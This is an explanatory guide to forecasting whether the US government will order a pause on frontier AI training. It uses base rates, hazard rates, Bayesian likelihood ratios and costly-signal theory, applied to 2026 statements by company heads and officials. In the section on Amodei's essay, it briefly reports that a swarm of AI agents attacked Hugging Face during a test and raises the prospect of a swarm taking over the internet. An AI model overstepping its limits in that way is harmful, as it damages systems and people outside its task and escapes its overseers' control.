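Everything in the table happened, so it can't show how often a demand for a moratorium succeeds. Suppose campaigners made 100 demands over some period and governments granted 10. A forecaster who remembers all 10 successes but only 10 of the 90 refusals would put the success rate at 50 percent, when it was really 10. (These numbers are invented.)

Successful moratoria are much easier to remember than failed attempts. In October 2026, when AI leaders were calling for a slowdown, KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) drew on a past pause in scientific research. Krueger's *Trump's Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible* (2026) draws its lesson from the June ban on Anthropic's models. A single example can prove that a moratorium is possible, but estimating how likely one is requires counting the failures too.

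Many calls for a ban or moratorium have failed. Campaigners have wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, since at least 2013. Governments have discussed one at the United Nations for years without agreeing on a treaty. Members of Congress introduced a moratorium on facial recognition in June 2020 and have reintroduced it since, but it never passed, although several cities restricted their own police's use of the technology. The bill targeted government use and would have let companies keep developing facial recognition. The failed calls on AI include the open letter of 2023, the statement of 2025, and an appeal for a global moratorium from more than 60 organisations and experts, reported in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

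Geoengineering is harder to classify. In 2010 the parties to the UN's biodiversity convention asked governments to avoid it, but the request was not binding and the United States is not a party. Tennessee and Florida have since banned it. According to AI Impacts, climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented most of the field experiments that would have to precede deployment, so the technology has largely stalled even though no federal order stopped it. That could count as a success if the question were whether research stops, but it counts as a refusal for the reference question.

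Existing catalogues are good places to look for precedents, but they can't provide a base rate for government orders because they collect cases of restraint and not failed demands. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists Heninger's three cases and 11 that nobody there has investigated, among them airships, fracking and dietary restrictions. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reported in an online discussion having a list of about 160 candidates, many of which need much more analysis. Charlie Harrison (2023) examined historical campaigns against technologies in *Efficacy of AI Activism* but warned that each case had received only two to four hours of research.

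Maas also points to an error in the other direction. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people remember the dangerous weapons that states built and forget those they abandoned, such as radiological "death dust" and a 10-gigaton bomb. When people do come across an abandoned technology, they tend to assume it would never have worked. He concludes that restraint has been more common than it looks. That is plausible, but most of his examples are governments dropping their own projects, often because of cost or infighting. They are better evidence about whether technologies get built than about whether Congress or a president will stop a private company.

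### From a yearly rate to a probability

A hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is *h* a year and stays constant, the probability of at least one event within *t* years is

P = 1 − exp(−*ht*).

At a hazard of 0.05 a year, the probability of a pause within two years is 1 − exp(−0.10), or 9.5 percent. This is slightly below 10 percent because a pause in the first year would already resolve the question, whatever happened in the second.

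The hazard of a pause probably changes over time, given how quickly regulators acted after crashes and meltdowns. To account for this, forecasters can add up the hazard over the period and use the total in place of *ht*. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a year for 23 months, then 1 a year for the single month after a disaster, adds up to 0.019 + 0.083 = 0.102, which gives a probability of 9.7 percent. Without the disaster, two years at 0.01 would give 2 percent. Most of the risk in this example comes from the month after the disaster, so a forecast made in a quiet period has to include the chance of such a month.

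By early December 2026, about 3.7 years had passed since the open letter of March 2023, and no government had imposed a pause. This is only weak evidence that a pause is very unlikely, because 3.7 years without one would be unsurprising under quite different hazards. If the hazard is *h* per year, the probability of no pause in that time is exp(−3.7*h*), which is 96 percent for a hazard of 0.01 and 61 percent for 0.135. Someone who found those two rates equally plausible in 2023 should now favour the lower one by only about 1.6 to 1. The absence of a pause is strong evidence only against very high rates. The probability of 3.7 years without a pause falls below 5 percent only if the hazard exceeds 0.81 per year, which corresponds to a 56 percent chance of a pause within any one year.

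To get a single estimate from zero events, forecasters need a prior, a description of which rates they found plausible before looking at the record. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/√*h*. In practice it adds half an event to the count:

estimated hazard = (events + 0.5) / years = 0.5 / 3.7 = 0.135 a year.

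That gives 12.6 percent for one year and 23.7 percent for two. (Averaging over all the plausible rates, instead of using only their mean, lowers these to 11.3 and 19.4 percent.)

Because the record contains no pauses, the 0.5 in the numerator comes entirely from the prior. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, adds a whole event and doubles the hazard to 0.27. A prior that adds a tenth of an event gives a hazard of 0.027, or a 2.7 percent chance of a pause within one year.

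The estimate also depends on the starting date. If we count from 3 September 2026, when Sanders announced his bill, only a quarter of a year has passed, and the Jeffreys estimate is 2 pauses a year, or an 86 percent chance of a pause within twelve months. If we count from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where researchers founded the field of AI, the chance is about 0.7 percent. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, but both come from the same formula as the 12.6 percent estimate.

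### A starting range

Other technologies can supply a longer record, which reduces the influence of the prior. The table below counts the years in which people seriously demanded a halt to each of seven technologies. The dates are debatable, especially those for when the arguments over cloning and recombinant DNA died down.

| Technology | Period counted | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 to 1980 | 6 |
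| Human cloning | 1997 to 2006 | 9 |
| Geoengineering | 2010 to 2026 | 16 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 to 2026 | 14 |
| Gain-of-function research | 2014 to 2026 | 12 |
| Facial recognition | 2020 to 2026 | 6 |
| Frontier AI | March 2023 to December 2026 | 3.7 |

In these 67 or so years, no binding federal measure stopped private developers for 90 days. The Jeffreys estimate is 0.5 / 67 = 0.0075 a year, or 1.5 percent over the two years of the reference question. Counting the drilling moratorium as one event raises the estimate to 1.5 / 67 = 0.022 a year, or 4.4 percent over two years. This second estimate is on the high side because it counts a moratorium from another industry but leaves out all the industries that had accidents and no moratorium.

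Both calculations count a year of argument about cloning the same as a year of argument about AI, which is hard to believe. If each year from another technology counts as a quarter of an AI year, the record shrinks to about 19.5 years and the two-year probability rises to 5 percent. Adding the drilling case at the same weight raises it to 7.4 percent.

Two patterns in past cases favor the lower figures. First, Maas observes that states found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. He judged in 2022 that AI had these features weakly or not at all, and AI developers now earn money at every stage of development. Second, the cases suggest that, without a disaster, federal officials are more likely to restrict public money than private work.

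Other considerations favour the higher starting probabilities. AI Impacts expects the history of nuclear power to be a better guide if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that officials can easily track, as frontier training does for now. Governments would also have only a few companies to stop. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of earlier studies, finds that a transformative technology can open a brief period in which governments seriously consider radical proposals, though most still fail. An average over decades would understate the chance of a pause during such a period.

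A defensible starting range for the reference question is therefore 1 to 8 percent, which is slightly wider than the calculations give because choosing different technologies or dates would have changed the results. The lower end corresponds to one pause in about 200 years, and the upper end to one in about 24. Starting at 0.1 percent assumes one pause in 2,000 years, which 67 years of mixed evidence can't support. A forecaster who starts at 20 percent is relying mostly on the half event that the Jeffreys prior adds.

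## Working out how much a signal should move the estimate

The starting range of 1 to 8 percent comes from the history of moratoria and ignores this week's news. Forecasters can take account of news with Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory that goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. In terms of odds, it is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

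The likelihood ratio is how probable a signal is if a pause is coming, divided by how probable it is if none is coming. If the signal is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the estimate doesn't change. CIA analysts tried this method in the 1960s and 1970s on questions such as whether a war was about to start. Zlotnick explains in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that the analyst assumes each hypothesis in turn and judges only how likely the evidence would be if it were true. Analysts who work this way have less reason to defend opinions they have already given.

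### Two invented signals

Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimate of 2 percent, or odds of 0.0204, and a member of Congress introduces a bill for a pause in the first half of 2027. The forecaster thinks this would happen in 95 percent of the futures that lead to a pause and in 80 percent of the others. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio of these percentages, 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19, gives new odds of 0.0242, or an estimate of 2.4 percent.

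Suppose instead that a president who has opposed a pause endorses one. The forecaster expects this in 60 percent of the futures that lead to a pause and in 3 percent of the others. The ratio is 20, which raises the odds to 0.408 and the estimate to 29 percent.

Counting futures gives the same answers. Out of 10,000 possible futures, 200 lead to a pause. The bill appears in 190 of those, but also in 7,840 of the other 9,800, so only 2.4 percent of the futures with a bill end in a pause. The president changes sides in 120 of the 200 and in 294 of the others, so 120 of the 414 futures in which the president changes sides, or 29 percent, end in a pause.

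The bill is much weaker evidence than the president's conversion, even though it accompanies more pauses, because such bills are also common when no pause follows. Even if every pause began with a bill, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.80 = 1.25, and the estimate could not rise above 2.5 percent.

Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* works through a similar case. Israel's finance minister had said that the country had an economy of war and scarcity. An analyst might think such a remark 99 percent likely if Israel was planning to attack Syria within 30 days, and 80 percent likely if it was not. The remark would then raise a 10 percent estimate of an attack only to 12 percent, even though it sounds ominous.

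The logarithm of a likelihood ratio is called its weight of evidence. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good considered the subject almost as important as probability itself. Forecasters can add weights instead of multiplying ratios. Alan Turing measured them in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm. The bill adds 0.7 decibans and the president's conversion adds 13. Raising the estimate from 2 percent to 50 percent takes about 17, so it would require 23 unrelated signals as weak as the bill.

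### Estimating a ratio without many past cases

CIA photo interpreters used Bayes' rule to identify military units. In Schweitzer's example, a group of ten tanks might appear in 90 percent of photographs of one kind of unit and 10 percent of photographs of another, a ratio of 9. The agency started with experts' guesses for these figures and later improved them by studying units it had already identified. Nobody can do the same for AI pauses, because there are none to study, so the top half of the ratio, how often a signal would appear before a pause, has to come largely from judgement.

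The bottom half of the ratio is easier to estimate, since every year so far has passed without a pause. Forecasters can count how often the signal appeared in those years. They can also look at similar episodes in other fields. For example, dozens of cloning bills failed, which suggests that new bills are common even when no ban follows.

When an event never occurs in a small record, it would be a mistake to put its probability at zero. Schweitzer warns that a single zero rules out a hypothesis permanently, however much evidence arrives later. As an invented example, say a forecaster finds 12 disputes in which a president opposed restricting an industry, and in none of them did the president change sides before the proposal failed. The Jeffreys prior for this kind of data adds half an event to the count and one to the number of disputes, which gives a probability of 0.5 / 13, or 3.8 percent.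 The ratio then can't exceed 13 / 0.5, or 26. Anyone who claims a ratio of 100 for such a signal needs a much longer record or a very good argument.

A range shows the uncertainty here better than a single figure. If the president's conversion could happen in 1 to 10 percent of futures without a pause, the ratio is between 60 and 6, and the new estimate is between 55 and 11 percent. For the bill, replacing 80 percent with a range of 70 to 90 percent gives a new estimate between 2.7 and 2.1 percent. Forecasters should therefore spend their time on the rare signals, where a small disagreement about how often the signal would appear without a pause can change the estimate a great deal.

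Having several people estimate the ratio separately also helps. In the CIA project that Schweitzer describes, each analyst submitted items of evidence, a coordinator circulated the combined list without names, and the analysts then rated every item independently. Their submissions overlapped surprisingly little. In early rounds, the reports showed which trend line belonged to which analyst, and a few analysts skewed their ratings to get the result they wanted. The names were then removed from those charts, and analysts were given a separate, signed chart for their hunches.

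Forecasters should combine several people's ratios by taking the geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging their weights of evidence. For ratios of 5, 20 and 80, the geometric mean is the cube root of 8,000, or 20. The ordinary average, 35, gives too much influence to the person with the highest ratio.

Some statements influence a decision more than they reveal about it. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst reasoning mechanically might have raised the estimate that missiles were coming, because Kennedy was likelier to give the warning if they were. But Kennedy hoped to prevent the shipment, so the warning might have made it less likely. For such cases, Zlotnick suggests imagining that the odds were even before the statement and estimating what they would be after it. Those new odds are the likelihood ratio.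 Forecasters could use the same method for a joint promise by AI companies to slow down, which might show that alarm is growing but also give Congress a reason to do nothing.

### Common errors

The most serious mistake is probably counting one cause several times. Suppose a leaked White House memo has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise an estimate of 2 percent to 5.8 percent. If five newspapers report the memo and a forecaster multiplies by 3 for each report, the combined ratio becomes 243 and the estimate rises to 83 percent. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* recommends counting events rather than reports, and merging items so closely related that rating both would be double counting.

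That advice came from a test in 1967, when CIA analysts reviewed the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis. They started from odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union sending strategic missiles. They gave signs of friction between Havana and Moscow a ratio of 1 to 1.2, and hints that Cuba would have new capabilities by September a ratio of 1.5 to 1. To account for doubts about a source, they raised each ratio to the power of the probability that the report was true. At 50 percent, 1.5 became 1.5^0.5, or 1.22. The odds against missiles fell to 3 to 1 by mid-September 1962 and to even in the first week of October. The analysts already knew how the crisis had ended, so this result is less impressive than it looks. The test also showed that removing duplicates can reduce a huge volume of intelligence to a few separate pieces of evidence, in which case the starting odds still matter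 a lot.

Separate events can also overlap as evidence. Once a president has endorsed a pause, a cabinet secretary's endorsement adds almost no evidence, because cabinet secretaries usually agree with presidents. The right likelihood ratio takes into account everything the forecaster already knows. Zlotnick makes the same point about troops moving towards a border. After weeks of threats and military alerts, the only plausible alternative to an invasion may be a very convincing bluff, and a bluffing government would move its troops as well. Even the most dramatic evidence can therefore have a ratio close to 1.

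Forecasters often overlook events that didn't happen, because newspapers seldom report them. If the first half of 2027 passes without a pause bill, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, and the estimate should fall from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The absence of a bill is far stronger evidence than a bill would have been. To account for such absences, Schweitzer's group occasionally added an item for the probability, under each hypothesis, that only the listed events would occur. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI expected to become less worried if years passed without certain dangerous capabilities appearing.

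An estimate should already account for the signals the forecaster expects. Today's figure should equal the average of the figures the forecaster might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. In the bill example, there is an 80.3 percent chance of moving to 2.37 percent and a 19.7 percent chance of moving to 0.51 percent, which averages to 2 percent. A forecaster who was almost certain the bill was coming learns little when it arrives. If the White House announces on Monday that the president will sign an order on Friday, most of the change in the estimate should come on Monday.

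A Senate hearing at which a witness warns of human extinction is weak evidence if there are several such hearings every year, even though it makes a strong impression. Experiments suggest that people overestimate the strength of weak signals and underestimate that of strong ones. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about a question with even starting odds. Participants treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were, and began to underestimate signals once the likelihood ratio exceeded about 1.8.

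The formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data would turn the bill's ratio of 1.19 into about 1.26, and the president's 20 into about 7.6. The average forecaster would then raise a 2 percent estimate to only 13 percent after the president's conversion, when the correct figure is 29 percent. This extrapolates from the experiment, since nobody in it started from 2 percent. But the researchers found a similar pattern in sports betting and stock options, where prices moved too much long before the outcome and too little near the end. Forecasters on a question that runs to the end of 2028 should therefore be most wary of overreacting to early news.

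Finally, many people leave an estimate unchanged as the deadline approaches. If the hazard rate is constant and the chance of a pause over two years is 2 percent, the estimate should fall to 1 percent after a year with no pause and no other news, and to 0.5 percent with six months left. A forecaster who still says 2 percent in July 2028 has in effect quadrupled the monthly risk without any evidence. This decline is predictable, but it doesn't mean the earlier estimates were too high, because there was always a small chance of a large jump. Forecasters also need to reassess old evidence. Zlotnick notes that no government's assurances are a permanent commitment, and a president's view in January 2027 may be a poor guide to that president's view 18 months later.

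In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who forecast 481 geopolitical questions in tournaments between 2011 and 2015, and found that the most accurate made frequent, small changes. Superforecasters, the top 2 percent in each season, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 percentage points on average, while the main sample made two and changed them by 20. Those who made small changes also tended to have better first estimates, which left them less to correct, so shrinking every change wouldn't necessarily help. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with changes 20 to 30 percent larger, accuracy improved very slightly. A jump from 2 to 29 percent is reasonable if the likelihood ratio really is 20.

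### Combining the routes

Forecasters may find it easier to estimate each route to a pause separately. If the routes are independent, no pause happens only when every route fails, so the probability of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ).

The routes are not independent, though, because the same event could open several of them. A major AI accident, for example, would make both an executive order and a statute more likely. Forecasters can account for this by estimating the routes' combined probability twice, once assuming an accident and once assuming none, and then averaging the two results, weighted by how likely each case is. The table does this for two routes with invented numbers.

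| | Chance of this future | Executive order | Statute | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major accident | 5% | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| No major accident | 95% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Overall | 100% | 3.45% | 2.48% | 4.9% |

Putting the two overall figures straight into the formula would give 5.8 percent, which is too high. The formula treats the order and the statute as independent, which implies that both happen in only 0.09 percent of futures. In this example they usually share a cause, so both happen in about 1 percent. The error is modest here and would be smaller if an accident made less difference. However the routes are connected, the true figure must lie between 3.45 percent, the probability of the more likely route, and 5.9 percent, the sum of the two.

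Separating the cases also lets the forecaster settle on a figure (70 percent) before an accident happens, because it will be hard to think calmly the day after. As in the earlier hazard example, most of the estimate (3.5 of the 4.9 points) comes from futures with an accident.

Some dependence may remain within each row. After an accident, Congress might see no need for a statute if the president had already issued an order, but might be much more eager to pass one if the president had refused. The forecaster should then estimate the chance of a statute given that no order came. If that chance is 60 percent rather than 40, the probability of at least one of the two is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60, or 80 percent.

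### Four tests for ranking signals

Forecasters don't have time to estimate a likelihood ratio for every headline. They can first sort signals by what the senders gave up or risked to send them, whether the senders have the power to act, how close the signals are to a binding act, and how rarely such signals appear when no pause follows.

The first test comes from the theory of costly signals. Sincere and insincere people can both make promises easily, so a statement is more informative if an insincere person would have been reluctant to make it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, for example with a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money now, as when they mobilise troops.

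*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more mechanisms, installment costs and reducible costs. The sender incurs installment costs later whatever happens, as with the upkeep of a foreign base. It incurs reducible costs immediately, but can recover them by carrying out the threat. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has applied all four mechanisms to AI policy. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), investment in testing facilities (sunk costs) and long-term tools for accounting for the chips in data centers (installment costs). An administration paying for these chip-accounting tools would give better evidence of its intentions than one that had only made a speech.

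A small cost may not make a signal much more credible. In Quek's experiments, low costs increased credibility for only one of the four types of signal, those with reducible costs. But the experiments measured what observers believed, and observers can be wrong. LEVYNA, a Czech research group, reports that in three experiments with more than 2,200 participants, the costly signals people chose under time pressure did not consistently predict whether they would cooperate later. Leaders also never bluff in Fearon's model, though he acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do.

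A forecaster should ask what this particular person would lose by faking the signal, as HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?* recommends, rather than how much they sacrificed to send it. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) explains that honest signals can require little sacrifice as long as cheating would hurt the sender. A senator whose voters want a pause can sponsor a bill insincerely and lose nothing, whereas a senator from a state full of data centers would be taking a risk. A company that has fallen behind might even profit from calling for a halt that froze its rivals.

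The second test matters because sincere people without power can do little to bring about a pause. A researcher who resigns from a well-paid job in protest gives strong evidence of sincerity but can't order anyone to stop training. The third test partly replaces the first as a decision gets closer, because once a president has signed a binding order, it no longer matters whether the president believes in it.

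A signal that is common even when no pause follows can't have a high likelihood ratio, however much its sender gave up to send it and however powerful that sender is. This is why the pause bill could never count for much. It is usually best to check how common a signal is first. The signals judged below are invented.

| Signal | Cost to the sender | Power to act | Closeness to a binding act | Rarity without a pause |
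|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher resigns in protest | High | None | Distant | Common |
| A senator in a safe seat sponsors a pause bill | Low | One vote in 100 | Several votes away | Common |
| A president who opposed a pause endorses one | High | Great | An order or a bill away | Rare |
| An agency publishes a draft order to halt training | High | Great, if the law allows it | One step away | Very rare |

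A strong signal may still not be worth watching for if it is very unlikely to appear. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) ranks questions by their value of information, which is how far each possible answer would move an estimate, weighted by how likely that answer is. On a simple version of this measure, finding out whether a bill appears would move the 2 percent estimate by 0.6 percentage points on average, and finding out whether the president changes sides would move it by 2.2 points, even though the answer to the second question is 96 percent likely to be no.

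McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, to find events that would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Eight skilled forecasters then judged the resulting questions. The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. A popular question about restrictions on computing power would have reduced the forecasters' uncertainty by only 0.13 percent, while one about AI causing large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response, would have reduced it by 6.34 percent. Forecasters can use the same method for a pause, but not the same scores, because restrictions on computing power could be part of a pause and the ranking would therefore be different.

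## What officials and company heads say

Most news about a possible AI pause is someone saying they do or don't want one. Forecasters can roughly rank these speakers by how much power they have over whether a pause happens and how much they risk by speaking.

An American president's statements carry the most weight, followed by those of agency heads with legal power over developers, such as the commerce secretary, whose department administers export controls. Agency heads seldom contradict the president in public because they can lose their jobs for it. The chair of a congressional committee can't halt development alone but has a large say in which bills get a hearing and a vote. Statements by ordinary members of Congress carry much less weight than those by chairs, and statements by candidates, who have no vote yet, carry even less.

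Company heads could stop their own training, but that wouldn't count under the reference question. Their statements matter because they lobby the government and could lose money if it acted on what they say. Former officials no longer have official power and usually have little to lose, although some still have influence with the president.

### What the company heads asked for in September 2026

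On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

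He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and he asked governments to require it of other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step might break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so he wanted a narrow waiver. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them.

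Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said his company would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave his support, as Garekar reports.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", though headlines called his proposal a slowdown and some readers took it for a pause. Even if Washington had granted everything he asked for, the reference question would probably still have resolved no. Evaluators don't stop training, and a waiver would let companies stop together but start again whenever they liked. A limit on the rate of progress counts only if it stops two developers' runs for 90 days, and he didn't propose one that strict.

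Amodei's request in June had been more coercive in one respect. He wanted binding rules under which the government would block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Those rules concerned release, not training. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while proposing legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A forecaster who had raised the estimated probability of a pause in September because Anthropic seemed to want one should then have reversed that increase.

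Altman's position is less clear. In July he said "we may have to pace" development and that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By August he had talked to the White House about building tools to slow AI down, and wanted government rather than any company to decide whether to use them, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). This is closer to a government-imposed pause than anything in Amodei's essay, but Altman was asking for the option of a pause and didn't say when he would want it used.

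### The answers from Trump and Sacks

Trump responded the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as also saying "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", before he blamed "negative forces" for raising things that wouldn't happen. On Monday he dropped that concession. He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China (Newsday, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). In the same series of posts, he boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. So he opposed slowing the industry down but did not object in principle to using federal power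 against an AI company.

David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI czar, also replied on 13 September. He wrote that companies frightened by their unreleased models should slow down, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He wanted the threat of product-liability lawsuits, rather than a government approval system, to discipline developers. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he also told the companies to stop asking for anything in return, which ruled out the antitrust waiver.

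Sacks was right that any one company can stop alone, but his answer doesn't help companies that will stop only if their rivals do. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes one market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages even talks on safety. If the administration refuses both a waiver and a mandate, such offers will probably never be tested.

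Trump's rejection should lower the estimated probability of a pause less than its tone suggests, because it surprised nobody who had followed him and because leaders have often favoured an activity until shortly before they halted it. Barack Obama announced an expansion of offshore drilling three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of German reactors a few months before Fukushima. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration said it saw no basis for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, and grounded it the following day. If a president sounds hostile in 60 percent of the futures that lead to a pause and 85 percent of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 0.7, which lowers an estimate of 2 percent to 1.4 percent. This adjustment applies only once, even if he repeats the rejection.

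### The United Nations and Xi's visit

Roll Call reports that at the UN General Assembly on 22 September he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and again said that whoever won the race would win. The speech added almost no evidence about whether the US would order a pause, but it showed that he would say the same to foreign governments, days before a meeting at which he could have bargained with China.

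Xi Jinping's three-day state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They announced no limit on training. The White House said both leaders preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as reporting "no specific new AI developments", and Trump as intending to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Xi's stated wish for AI to stay "under human control" rules out very little.

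Several Democrats had hoped for more. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Inspections would have been a much stronger signal than the incident channel, as the role of verification in Eisenhower's test halt suggests. A channel for reporting accidents doesn't let either government check what the other is training, and a president could want one even if he wasn't considering a pause. The agreement is worth a ratio of perhaps 1.1, mostly because officials could discuss verification at the November dialogue.

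### Rules that suit the people asking for them

Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, meaning that the warnings were a hoax. Critics on the left share his suspicion but argue it more carefully. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but finds that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. The company was winning the race at the time, it already followed the testing practices it wanted imposed on others, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubts that evaluators based at Anthropic would stay independent, because the company could hire them away at several times their salary. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. From the right, Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation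 for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that the company can't afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

Amodei had replied to this charge in August, saying Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed frontier companies down, according to Fortune (2026). A company that asks for limits on its own product puts its revenue at risk if the government might agree. Stocks slipped on the Monday after the essay, which suggests investors saw a small chance that it would. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and calling for slower growth could put off buyers.

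But how much a company gives up depends on which limit it asks for. Amodei argued in his own essay that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If that is right, Anthropic gave up little by asking for it, and an insincere executive in his position could have done the same. An offer to pause if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until everyone else agrees. Letting outsiders into the building with a right to publish what they find meant giving up more, and Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

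If the critics are right that the companies want rules that protect their lead, the companies will lobby hard for testing, audits and perhaps licences, making such rules more likely. They would strongly oppose a halt that stopped their own training runs. The self-interest objection therefore gives forecasters a reason to raise the probability of regulation and lower that of a pause.

Opponents of a slowdown also have interests at stake. Jensen Huang dismissed the risks as overblown, which was predictable because his company, Nvidia, sells AI chips.

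### How often politicians do what they say

Politicians keep more of their promises than most people think. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that governed alone kept the largest share, followed by parties in coalitions and then parties outside government. Coalition parties kept more of their pledges if they held the top post or if a partner had made a similar pledge. An earlier comparison by Royed found that Britain's Conservatives under Margaret Thatcher carried out more than 80 percent of their pledges, while Republicans under Ronald Reagan carried out closer to 60 percent. An American president has to share power with Congress and the courts, while a British prime minister with a majority mostly does not.

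Counts for individual presidents show a lower share of promises kept. The fact-checking site PolitiFact judged that Obama kept just under half of more than 500 promises, and that Trump in his first term kept just under a quarter of about 100 and broke about half. These figures are not comparable with the academic ones because PolitiFact chose which promises to track and counted compromises separately.

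Presidents' requests to Congress give a more useful figure for forecasting a pause. Political scientists Donna Hoffman and Alison Howard examined State of the Union addresses from 1965 onwards and found that Congress enacted about 43 percent of presidents' requests, in whole or in part. Congress enacts roughly 3 percent of all the bills its members introduce. These rates correspond to odds of about 0.75 and 0.03, so a presidential request seems to multiply the odds of enactment by about 24.

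That is too high, because presidents tend to request what they think they can get, while members introduce many bills that they expect to fail. The 43 percent also includes requests that were only partly enacted. If Congress turned a president's proposed pause into a reporting requirement, that would count as a partial success for the president, but the answer to the reference question would be "no". Still, the calculation suggests that the earlier ratio of 20 for a president's endorsement of a pause is at the high end of what history supports.

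Pledges to leave policy alone are also easier to keep than pledges to change it. Trump can keep his promise not to slow AI by doing nothing, unless a disaster makes inaction unpopular.

### A committee chair and a prime minister

*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". This was mildly surprising, since the president, a fellow Republican, had just said that he was the only guardrail AI needed. The statement commits Guthrie to very little, because he named no date or vote, and officials might never use the switch.

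Guthrie will also lose his chair in January 2027, just as the period of the reference question begins, because Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Maria Cantwell, who was in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee if her party won, has called for "constant oversight" of frontier models, which also falls short of a pause. From January, her statements will deserve more attention than his.

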